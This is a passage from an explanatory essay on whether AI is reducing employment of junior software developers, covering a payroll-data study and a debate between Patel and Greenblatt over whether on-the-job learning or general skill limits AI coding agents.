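The best-known study of employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In these records, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up much better. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were taking over checkable tasks, since junior developers do more of them.

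The decline may also have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose sharply. From 2022, an American tax rule also required companies to spread the deduction for software salaries over several years, which made engineers more expensive to employ. The timing counts against AI as the only cause, because the decline began when language models could do very little engineering by themselves.

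Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing workers within the same company. Higher interest rates may lead a company to hire fewer people of every kind, but they don't obviously explain why it would cut young programmers more than young people in jobs that AI affects less. The gap remained in this comparison, which is decent evidence that AI had some effect, though a company that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 would show the same pattern.

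The data also end before the agents of 2026 existed. A similar study with newer records could show whether the decline has reached engineers in their thirties. If AI still lacks local knowledge, experienced engineers who stay at one company should be safer than equally experienced ones looking for a new job, because newcomers lack it too. Comparing those two groups would be more informative than counting all developers together.

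### Was learning on the job the real limit?

In his 2025 reply to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt argued that something other than an inability to learn on the job was usually holding models back, and software engineering was his main example. He thought models typically failed there because they were poor agents or got confused.

He was right about the models of that time, and later progress supports his diagnosis. Models have since become much better at programming without any breakthrough in lasting learning. By METR's estimate, the best models can now do about half of well-specified tasks that take an expert 17 hours. If a lack of on-the-job learning had been the main obstacle to such tasks, better training before release shouldn't have helped so much.

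The same progress makes a lack of local knowledge a more likely cause of the remaining failures. Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job was very useful and doubted that AI would automate office work on a massive scale without further advances. He and Patel disagreed mainly about what was limiting AI at the time.

He also thought developers could get around the problem. For Patel's podcast work, he suggested ordinary extra training with a little reinforcement learning, which nobody had yet turned into an easy-to-use product. This is more promising for a large codebase than for most jobs, because a codebase comes with tests and a record of every past change. A company could use these to build its own practice environment. That environment would teach a model how the billing software works, but not the reason for the second signature if nobody had written it down.

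FrontierCode's results suggest that much of what still separates models from good engineers is general skill, as Greenblatt said. Models fail to infer unstated constraints, but this supports Patel less than it might seem to, because the maintainers designed the tasks so that a capable newcomer could work those constraints out. Opus 4.8 needed better judgment about code, not six months on the project, to see that a warning should go through one function from beginning to end. A developer can try to train that judgment before release.

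The weak results on Asawa and colleagues' codebase tasks suggest the opposite, but poor results at learning don't show how much of the work in an ordinary company depends on learning.

An employer could find that out from its own records. For each rejected change, reviewers could note whether the information the agent needed was in the code, in another document, or only in a colleague's head. Better general skill would fix the first group of failures, and better access to documents would fix many in the second. If most rejections belong to the third group, Patel is right about that company, and a more skilled model that can't learn on the job won't help it much.
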